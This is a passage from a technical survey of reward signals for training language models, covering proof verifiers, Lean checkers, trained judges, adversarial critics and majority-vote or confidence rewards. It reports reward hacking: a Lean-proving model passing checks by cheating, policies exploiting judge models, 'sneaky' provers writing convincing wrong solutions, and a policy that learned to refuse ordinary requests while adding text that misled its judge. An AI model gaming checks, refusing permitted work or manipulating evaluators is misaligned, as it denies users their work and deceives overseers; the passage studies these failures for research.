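Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is a form of pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof as soon as any check finds a fault. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority voting barely improved proof checking, while pessimistic verification kept improving it as they added checks. Their most efficient version checks the whole proof first, then concentrates on each half, then on smaller pieces, and stops at the first fault. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of faulty proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

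Some of that loss came from errors in the benchmark's labels. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that the benchmark labelled correct but GPT-5 had rejected. Nine had critical errors that the human annotators had missed, nine had minor errors, and the complaints about the other two were nonsense. With the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 complaints were nonsense. Pessimism therefore suits a strong verifier, but a weak one needs something like a meta-verifier to filter its complaints.

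Kong and colleagues added an eight-pass rule at the end of their training pipeline. They tested each stage on 94 held-out proofs, so differences of a few points may be chance:

| Verifier, with each change added in turn | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict and analysis | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| More expert-annotated hard proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 |
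| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| All eight passes must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |

The extra hard proofs were mostly invalid, so the verifier learned to reject too much. Adding about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections reversed this. The eight-pass rule then lost 2 points on valid proofs and gained 8 on invalid ones. This is a good trade for a reward, because a policy can learn to produce the faults that a verifier misses.

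But the eight passes were far from independent. If they had been, the rule would have cut the acceptance of valid proofs from 81.4% to about 19%. The same correlation limits how many more invalid proofs the rule rejects. A single pass accepted 23% of them and all eight passes accepted 15%, so roughly two-thirds of the mistakes remained after seven more passes. If 40 of 100 rollouts were valid, the final verifier would reward about 32 valid proofs and 9 invalid ones. Kong and colleagues used it to grade models but did not train one with it, so nobody knows whether a policy would learn to write more of the invalid proofs that it accepts.

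### What a formal checker certifies

A proof assistant avoids these errors of judgement. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, usually by computer. The remaining weakness is that the formal statement may not mean what its author intended.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. They flagged 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 mechanically. One problem's formal statement assumed that no number smaller than $N$ was a period of a certain sequence. Zero trivially counts as a period in Lean, so the assumptions contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. A policy could therefore earn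 the reward without doing any of the intended mathematics. Lean's arithmetic can also change a statement's meaning, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

The software around the checker can have loopholes too. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the pass rate of a model being trained to write Lean proofs surged at around step 80, and traces the surge to proofs that passed the existing checks by cheating. Stricter inspection of the proof code largely stopped the cheating.

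A sound formal proof may cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how to test what such code proves. According to a passage from that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said it did. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One is enough to disprove it, but the accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

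The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. This may not matter much to a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to a trainer who wants to reward good written proofs. A model translating a faulty argument into Lean could repair it, and the faulty version would then get the reward.

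Lean can instead supply the labels for training a verifier that reads prose. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) had a model write each step of a proof both in words and in Lean, without seeing Lean's response. Steps before the first failure in Lean were labelled correct, and the failed step and all later steps were labelled incorrect. A second model discarded failures that came only from the formal syntax. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human annotation. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% for one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. It also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

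The labels are noisy, though. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps labeled with the two most common classes of mathematical error and judged 26 of them sound. The method starts from theorems already stated formally, so it avoids translating the statement but can't produce labels where no formal statement exists.

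## When only overall quality counts: trained judges and adversarial critics

A story can contain no errors and still be dull, so looking for faults, as a proof verifier does, is not enough to judge its quality. When neither a reference answer nor a rubric captures what makes a response good, a judge can rate the response as a whole. The judge learns from responses that people or a stronger model have already rated.

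### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise judge reads one response and gives it a score. A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, so it doesn't have to apply a consistent scale. But comparing every pair in a group of eight rollouts takes 28 calls instead of eight, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the response it reads first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware.

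Their pairwise reward for a rollout was the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beat. A rollout that beat five of the other seven would get 5/7, or about 0.71. These win rates always average one half within a group, however good the rollouts are, so the training reward can't show whether the policy is improving. The researchers tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

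Pointwise scores do show progress, but they are coarse. If the judge gives every response in a group 7 out of 9, GRPO learns nothing from it. Liu and colleagues therefore used the expected score

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the score $x$. Suppose 7 is the most likely score for two responses, with a probability of 70% each time. If the remaining 30% is on 8 for one response and on 6 for the other, their rewards are 7.3 and 6.7, and GRPO can tell them apart. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, likewise get more detailed feedback from a judge by using finer score scales, repeating the evaluation and splitting it into criteria.

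### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons in writing provides a better reward than one that outputs a score directly. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the "gold" judge that defined good performance. It scored responses to a broad mix of user requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its judgements.

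The direct judges learned to predict only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with the score, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat s$ is the smaller judge's. A judge that is one point off still earns 0.99, and one that is nine points off earns nothing. Invalid scores earn −1. This stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to below 1%.

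The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge served as the oracle reward and scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. Every rollout needed a call to the judge, and the 8B reasoning judge wrote 982 tokens on average before giving a score. Hosting a reasoning judge took 32 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours, as many GPUs as training the policy.

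By the end of training, most policies scored close to the maximum with the judge they had trained against, but their scores from the gold judge varied much more. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
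| 14B, direct score | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct score, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.99 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.34 | High |

Policies hacked the direct judges at every size. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but didn't prevent the hacking. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

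A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses poorly predicted how well it would train policies. The 14B direct judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, and adding rubrics raised its agreement above that of any other judge in the table. Huang and colleagues had found the same mismatch among verifiers that compare answers. The amount of reasoning mattered more. Policies exploited an 8B judge that averaged 43 tokens more severely than one that averaged 200, and neither judge's policies matched those trained with the 982-token judge.

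### High scores for refusing the task

With the two judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning, the gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and to add text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as the correct response. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected.

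The gold judge's instructions already warned against manipulative outputs, because the researchers had seen some in earlier trials. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still missed it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but a policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge used a similar kind of manipulation to reach 86.2%, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. The policies based on Qwen models scored lower.

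In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the hacking was visible because the oracle reward stalled while the training reward rose sharply. Here, both rewards rose together, probably because the smaller judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, so an output that fooled one would usually fool the other. Results from the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone support this explanation. Those judges also reasoned in writing but had never seen the gold judge's reasoning, and the outputs that exploited them did not get high scores from the gold judge.

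GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so its failure is more worrying. It may share weaknesses with the gold judge, though, because both come from the same developer. A panel of unrelated judges would be a safer oracle, but here anyone who read a few outputs would have noticed the problem.

The results therefore show that reasoning judges imitate the gold judge better, but not that they produce better policies. Some of the slow early gains may have been real, since the published example comes from step 1,100, after the scores had risen sharply.

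### Training the verifier on attempts to fool it

The judges in these experiments stayed fixed while the policy trained, so a policy that found a weakness could keep exploiting it. Adversarial training updates the judge too, using outputs meant to defeat it. An early example for language models is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study on grade-school mathematics problems.

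One model, the prover, wrote solutions in two roles. In its helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that a much smaller verifier found convincing. In its sneaky role, it earned reward for convincing solutions that were wrong. Training went in rounds:

1. Train a verifier from scratch to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from provers in earlier rounds.
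2. Train the prover in both roles against this verifier, until its sneaky solutions are as convincing as its helpful ones.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for its batch. If $V'$ is positive, the prover earns $V'$ when the solution suits its role and $-V'$ when it doesn't. If $V'$ is zero or negative, the prover earns −1, even if the solution suits its role. A stricter reward, which always ranked solutions that suited the role above those that didn't, however convincing they were, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it let the two roles develop different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

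To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers solely to attack them. Successful attacks took more training steps in later rounds. Two of the three kinds of attack could exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute until round 4. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

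The training also kept solutions from becoming harder for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Training the prover only for correct answers made it more accurate, but contractors judged its solutions less reliably because they were hard to follow. The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often, though less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness.

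The game needed a known final answer for every training problem because the researchers used it to decide which solutions were wrong, but essays have no such answer.

### Checking one doubtful claim

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, need only a way to check individual claims. Suppose a biography is good only if every claim in it is true. Let $R(a, c)$ be 1 if claim $c$ in response $a$ is true and 0 if it is false. The response passes if the product of these values is 1, which is the same as requiring the smallest of them to be 1:

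$$\prod_{c} R(a, c) = \min_{c} R(a, c)$$

Finding the minimum by checking every claim is expensive. For a program, where $c$ is a possible test, it is impossible because there are endless inputs to try. RLAC trains a second model, the critic, to find the failure instead:

$$\max_{\text{generator}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(a, c)]$$

The critic picks a claim it predicts is wrong, and an external validator checks it. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the claim is correct, the rewards are reversed. Neither model gains by sounding persuasive, because the validator decides the reward. But the critic has to choose well. If three of a biography's 30 claims were false, checking one at random would find no error 90% of the time.

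Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. In each round, the generator wrote ten biographies per person, the critic named four claims in each, and the validator checked them against Wikipedia. That makes 4,800 checks a round, or 76,800 over 16 rounds. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a fixed reward model that gives one overall score. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

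| Method | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than FactTune-FS and used 5.7 times fewer checks, although its biographies contained slightly fewer true claims. With four-sentence biographies it used only 4.4 times fewer, because there were fewer claims to skip. These counts exclude the computation needed to train and run the critic.

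For code, the critic proposes test cases. RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training, compared with about 7.86 million for a method that rewarded passing an existing test suite. RLAC's average benchmark scores were slightly higher, at 53.2 against 52.3 with one starting model and 56.6 against 55.9 with another. Tests take little compute, so running fewer of them matters less here than the critic's ability to look for failures that the suite doesn't cover.

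Both the validator and the continued training of the critic mattered. Replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones lowered the share of true claims from the 4B model to 0.607, below its starting point of 0.619. Freezing the critic produced a slightly higher share than full RLAC (0.825 against 0.817), but the generator achieved this by making fewer claims. Its biographies contained 17.77 true claims on average, down from 19.62 before training, while full RLAC raised the number to 21.58. The generator gets no reward for including a true claim, so it can still avoid penalties by leaving claims out, and an adapting critic only weakens that incentive.

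On code, 42.3% of a frozen critic's tests exposed real errors at first, but this fell to 33.9% as the generator adapted. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Freezing the critic had only a small effect on the final policy. On HumanEval, full RLAC scored 93.3% and the frozen version 92.1%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

RLAC also needs a validator that can check the critic's objections, which limits where it can work. A critic could object that an essay's second paragraph is dull, but the validator would have no reference like Wikipedia to check that against.

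### Telling expert answers from the policy's

For work of that kind, a trainer may still have good examples. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a critic to tell an expert's answer from the policy's, and reward the policy for answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's. The approach comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. If $r_\phi$ is the learned reward, the trainer updates it in the direction

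$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. Each update raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's current ones. If the two kinds of answer become indistinguishable, the terms cancel and the reward stops changing.

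A critic that saw one answer at a time made training unstable, since it could only guess once the policy's answers were good. Cai and colleagues therefore show it both answers to the same question and let it declare a tie. With the tie values that did best in their validation tests on mathematics, the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
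| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

The critic does best by naming an answer only when its confidence is above 55%. Otherwise it declares a tie, which gives the policy a fixed reward of 0.60 instead of one that depends on a guess. The same model serves as both critic and policy. Its critic training also includes answers from earlier in training, so that it can still spot old mistakes. For a 1.5B model, removing those earlier answers alone lowered accuracy on DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, from 41.3% to 35.4%, and removing the tie option alone lowered it to 38.6%.

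In the main experiments, the method beat every alternative that did not use a checker. In the first task below, the policy combines four numbers to make 24. The poetry figure is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to an expert's.

| Training method | Number puzzle, 1.5B (%) | DeepMath, 7B (%) | Poetry, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
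| Rewarding the probability of the expert's answer | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| Critic comparing expert and policy answers | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Exact checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

The mathematics results are more trustworthy because an exact checker scored them. But the critic's task in mathematics was close to comparison with a reference answer, since one answer in every pair came from the answer key. Poetry is a better test of judging overall quality. The probability reward's poor result on poetry makes sense, because a good poem need not share any wording with the expert's. However, the only evidence that the poems improved comes from GPT-5's judgments. GPT-5 took no part in the training, but that does not guarantee reliable judgments, because GPT-4.1 also took no part in training in the experiments where a policy fooled it by refusing to write.

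A critic that learns to recognise experts' answers can also rely on habits that have nothing to do with quality, such as the experts' favourite poetic form. The policy then earns reward for copying those habits, and could lose reward for an answer that is better than the expert's but looks different.

### OpenAI's reported universal verifier

OpenAI may have a judge that works across many of these tasks, but it has not published the method, and most of what is known comes from the press. In August 2025, an article on the technology news site The Information called "universal verifiers" OpenAI's secret weapon. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on The Information's reporting, describes a system that automatically rates the quality of responses, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also reports that OpenAI used the system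 for the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The company's researchers have been less specific in public. Noam Brown, in a thread quoted by Simon Willison, credited the olympiad result to new general-purpose techniques for hard-to-verify tasks. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei (not the Jason Wei of verifier's law) hoped the methods would carry over to other fields, but noted that people agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on how good a poem is. The medal is therefore weak evidence that a universal verifier can judge creative writing. None of these accounts explains how OpenAI trains the verifier or keeps policies from exploiting it.

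## When there are no labels: rewarding agreement and confidence

The rewards so far all depend on something besides the policy, such as a reference answer, a rubric, a trained judge or examples of expert work. A trainer who has only prompts can still get a signal from the policy's own outputs. One kind of reward measures whether the rollouts for a prompt agree, and another measures how confident the policy is in its outputs. Both assume that the policy tends to be more consistent or more confident when it is right.

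### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned agreement into a reward. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Each question goes through four steps:

1. Sample 64 rollouts and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most common answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every rollout with that answer and 0 to the rest.
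4. Update the policy with GRPO, using 32 of the rollouts.

If $a_i$ is the answer in rollout $i$, the majority-vote reward is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{a_i = \hat a\}, \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_j \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a\}$$

The winning answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not a majority. Three of the eight rollouts in the earlier group were right, so if no wrong answer appears more than twice, the vote gives the same rewards as a perfect checker.

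Zuo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each benchmark. These are some of their 2025 results, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 23.3 | 60.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 | 0 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
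| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 | 69.2 | 89.6 | 90.9 |

After training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than a vote over 64 answers from the original model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its progress closely matched that of a policy trained on the true answers.

The largest gains call for caution because the Qwen2.5-Math models may have seen these problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, 20% of AIME 2024 problems and none of the newer AIME 2025 problems. They also found that the official chat template lowers this model's score before training, so part of a gain can come from learning the format. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced none of the AIME 2024 problems in the same test, and its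 instruction-tuned version still improved with TTRL. However, its 5.4-point gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems.

### Wrong labels with mostly right rewards

The most common answer is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. But using a wrong answer as the label does less damage than one might expect from these error rates, because the reward depends only on whether each rollout matches the label.

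Suppose that none of 16 rollouts is correct and that the most common wrong answer has three votes. The label is wrong, and three wrong rollouts get a reward of 1. The other 13 get 0, which is what they deserve, so 13 of the 16 rewards are right. If the correct answer is present but loses the vote, its rollouts get the wrong reward too. With $n$ rollouts, $m$ votes for the winning wrong answer and $c$ correct rollouts, the share of right rewards is

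$$1 - \frac{m + c}{n}$$

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Questions with a correct label have no wrong rewards, so the 8% of rewards that were wrong all came from the 63% of questions with wrong labels. On those questions, about 13% of rewards were wrong on average. The policy's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

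Reward accuracy can therefore overstate how good the rewards are for training. In the group of 16, a perfect checker would give every rollout 0, so GRPO would get no learning signal from the group. Under the majority vote, the three wrong rollouts that agree get an advantage of +2.08 and the other 13 get −0.48. Although 81% of the rewards are correct, the update only reinforces the shared wrong answer.

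A weak policy can also receive more accurate rewards than a stronger one, because its wrong answers rarely match each other. If a policy settles on one wrong answer, $m$ grows and the rewards become less accurate. In the AIME run, reward accuracy later fell below its starting level but stayed above 75%.

### Voting on meaning

Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Exact matching would count "reduced blood flow" and "decreased blood flow" as different answers and split their votes. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Its method, EMPO, compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. The comparison uses fixed rules for mathematics; for other subjects, it uses General-Reasoner's verifier, giving it one of the policy's answers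 in place of the reference.

EMPO also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a soft one. If a rollout's answer falls in a cluster of $k$ among $G$ rollouts, its reward is $k/G$. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the case against a hard vote, which throws away everything about the answers except which one is most common. The difference is easy to see in a group of eight with clusters of four, three and one:

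| Cluster size | Reward, hard vote | Reward, EMPO | Advantage, hard vote | Advantage, EMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.500 | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.375 | −1.00 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | −1.00 | −2.32 |

Soft voting puts a smaller penalty on a close runner-up, which helps if the runner-up is correct. But it puts a much larger penalty on an answer that appears only once, even if that answer is the policy's first success on a difficult problem.

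To limit the damage from bad votes, EMPO skips some prompts. It measures disagreement with the semantic entropy

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of rollouts in cluster $c$. If $H$ is very high, the policy is probably guessing. If it is very low, the policy has little left to learn and further training could make it overconfident.

On MMLU-Pro, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for GRPO with reference answers. Much of this gain may come from learning how to present an answer, since the model scored 46.8% before EMPO training when its prompt included five worked examples.

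The method also uses more supervision than its description suggests. The clustering model was trained on Gemini's labels, and an earlier attempt with a weaker clustering model led to frequent reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues used the dataset's reference answers to select questions, keeping only those with short answers and excluding any that mentioned a proof. The experiment therefore extends voting to short answers whose wording varies, but not to open-ended writing.

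### Three measures of confidence

A confidence reward is computed from the probabilities the policy gives to tokens as it writes, so it needs no final answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. Let $p_t$ be the policy's distribution over the vocabulary at step $t$, $y_t$ the token it picks, $T$ the length of the rollout and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

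| Reward | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Giving most of the vocabulary very little probability |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Concentrating probability on one or a few tokens |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Likely tokens and short rollouts |

The KL divergence in the first row measures how far $p_t$ is from uniform. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it equals

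$$\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p_t) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$$

Every token in the vocabulary counts equally in this sum, so self-certainty depends heavily on the tokens that the policy considers unlikely. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so it depends more on the likely ones. The two can disagree. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and two possible distributions:

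| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 |

The policy is far more confident in the first case when confidence is measured by entropy, but more confident in the second when it is measured by self-certainty. In the second case, the policy gives two tokens similar probabilities and all the others almost none.

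Like VeriFree's reward, sequence probability is a product of token probabilities that shrinks with each extra token, so it strongly favours short text. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this effect but still rewards predictable wording.

None of these numbers is the probability that an answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for learning from low entropy: the policy must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the given tasks. Checking the second condition requires some labelled examples.

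In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the only reward and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with seven rollouts for each. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench asks for programs, and CRUXEval asks what a given program will output.

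| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, rewards from voting worked nearly as well as rewards from the true answers, and self-certainty did slightly worse than voting. On code, which none of these policies had trained on, self-certainty did best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it generalises better because it rewards the whole rollout instead of only the result. Their policy did write longer and more detailed reasoning, but this evidence comes from one small model with low coding scores, so the advantage may not hold for stronger models.

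### Why errors can cancel across a batch

Voting comes close to training on true answers, which is puzzling because the vote on a single question can only return the answer the policy already prefers. Yet TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, so many of the preferred answers must have changed from wrong to right.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at the whole batch. Each update sums the gradients from many prompts and applies the result to shared parameters. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the policy's output for that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the output for its own prompt, and matters mainly if many wrong labels push the policy in the same direction.

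Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update from true labels and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from majority votes. Wilson and colleagues write

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - \beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E$$

where $E$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{true}}$. The shrinkage $\beta$ only makes the step shorter, much like a lower learning rate, while $E$ turns it in a different direction. Suppose that 64 of 256 prompts have wrong labels and each contributes an error of length 1 to $E$. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about √64, or 8. If they all point the same way, it has a length of 64. The useful gradients do share a direction, so in a large batch they outgrow unrelated errors, however common those errors are.

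To test this, Wilson and colleagues recorded a compressed gradient for every rollout from five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which let them calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same rollouts. They measured agreement by the cosine between two updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for noise from sampling prompts, they found that the cosine between the vote and true-label updates was between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models (sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1).

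The strongest evidence comes from deliberately corrupting the true labels. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Wrong rewards (%) | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| True labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| True labels, more flipped according to length | 31.4 | −0.13 |
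| A general reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |

The length rule rejected the longest correct rollouts and accepted the shortest incorrect ones, so all its errors favoured shorter rollouts. Random flips at the same error rate left the direction intact, but the length rule nearly destroyed it. Confidence rewards are more prone to this problem than votes because they favour the same kind of writing on every prompt. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, the cosine for length-adjusted self-certainty fell to 0.76–0.79.

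Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same prompts, once with each kind of label. Of 66 hard held-out problems whose majority answer was initially wrong, 13 had a correct one after 20 steps of training on votes. Resampling alone would change about 7% of them, or five. Since the policy never trained on these problems, the improvement must have come from what it learned from other problems.

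### Where the explanation fails

Matching updates did not lead to equally good policies. On MATH-500, a vote over 64 answers was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after 20 steps of training on votes and 84.5% after training on true labels. Single answers improved almost as much with votes as with true labels (23.7 points versus 26.2). Training on votes had mostly made the policy give its preferred answer more reliably. Doubling the batch did not close the gap. The gap may be partly due to errors building up from one step to the next, since over nine steps they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

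The main comparison also left out every group whose true rewards were all equal, since those groups have no true-label update to compare with. This excludes cases like the 16 wrong rollouts above, where voting does the most obvious harm. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 prompts for Qwen3-4B, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the size of $E$ relative to the true update rose from 0.43 to 0.75, so a batch of that size contained considerably more error.

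The explanation predicts problems when many questions lead to the same misconception, or when the policy sees the same questions repeatedly. Old labels also cause problems. After 20 steps, votes from the current policy recovered 98% of the true update, while votes from the original model recovered only 63%, even though the original model's labels were almost as accurate.

Cancellation across a batch does not easily explain TTRL's best-known result. In three models, the useful shared direction outweighed the differences between prompts only in batches of at least 37 to 66 prompts. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and TTRL went through them 80 times. Cancellation better explains training on large, varied sets of questions. Even those runs were short, and He and colleagues found that agreement and confidence rewards sharpen the policy's existing preferences and eventually collapse in long training.

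### Which tasks have an answer to vote on

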